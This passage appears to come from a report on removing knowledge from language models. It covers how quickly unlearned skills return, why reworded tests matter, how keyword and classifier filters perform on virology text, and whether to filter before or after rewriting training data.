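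Unlearning that does change the weights also seems to leave much of the knowledge in place. Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never learned to respond to check with models that had learned it and then lost it. Starting from the same score, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as the others needed to relearn it. Some of the unlearned models regained most of the skill during further training that didn't teach it. Rathi and Radford similarly found that, in medicine, filtered models needed 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as an unlearned model to match an unfiltered one, depending on the kind of filter.

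### Consequences for practice

The case for testing with new wordings is the strongest. It is directly supported by the unlearning results and by the contrast between the two tests of O'Brien and colleagues, in which the same filtered models seemed to have kept half of their knowledge or almost none. Rewording can also correct the opposite error, in which a test underestimates what a model knows. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows that a multiple-choice test can penalize a model for unfamiliar phrasing in the answers, even when the model knows the fact. It proposes giving each answer in several wordings. Otherwise, a developer might mistake wrong answers caused by unfamiliar phrasing for successful removal.

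Researchers have tested filters that match on meaning, but not against the problem in the invented example. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on scientific papers would miss the same knowledge elsewhere, so they had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and used these to train and test their filters. The keyword list alone caught 98 percent of the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Adding the classifier mainly reduced the amount of harmless text removed and didn't remove more of the target knowledge. Technical terms probably survive most rewording, which makes keywords effective for virology. A filter that recognizes meaning should have a larger advantage for facts that can be stated in ordinary words, such as a patient's diagnosis or a person's employer. That is an inference, as is the claim that catching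 the last few distinct restatements matters more than catching the last few copies.

The advice to filter before rewriting is also an inference, since none of these studies compared the two orders. If a developer rewrites each of the 20 surviving restatements 29 times, the fact gains 580 new texts, each worded differently, and the filter may miss any of them. Deleting one document beforehand prevents all 29 of its rewrites. A second filtering pass after rewriting would still be useful, because the rewriter may add facts that weren't in the original.
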